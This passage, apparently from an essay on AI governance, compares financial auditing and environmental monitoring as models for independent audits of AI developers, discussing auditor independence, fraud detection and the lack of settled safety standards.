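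Financial audit is a better model than environmental monitoring for judging what happens inside a company, because most of the important evidence about an AI developer is in its records rather than in emissions that can be measured from outside. Accountants have spent more than a century learning to examine confidential records and give outsiders an opinion they can use. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors check a developer's published report on a model as they would a financial statement, and its safety and security measures as they would a company's financial controls.

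But financial audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, according to Brundage and colleagues, and that is the task that matters most here. Enron, the energy company that collapsed after an accounting scandal, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen had a lot to lose by upsetting its client. An AI evaluator with only a few possible clients would face similar pressure. Cotra's objection also applies, since there are no settled rules for deciding whether a model is safe.

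The environmental research is most useful on the problem of auditor independence, because the Gujarat experiment tested a remedy for it. Raji and colleagues also cite some support from finance, a study in which auditors subject to inspection by the American audit regulator did better work than those it could not inspect. An AI auditor could take its working methods from accountancy and still use Gujarat's rules on appointment, pay and rechecks. Rechecking a model would be harder than rechecking a chimney's emissions, though, because two competent, honest evaluators can disagree about a model.
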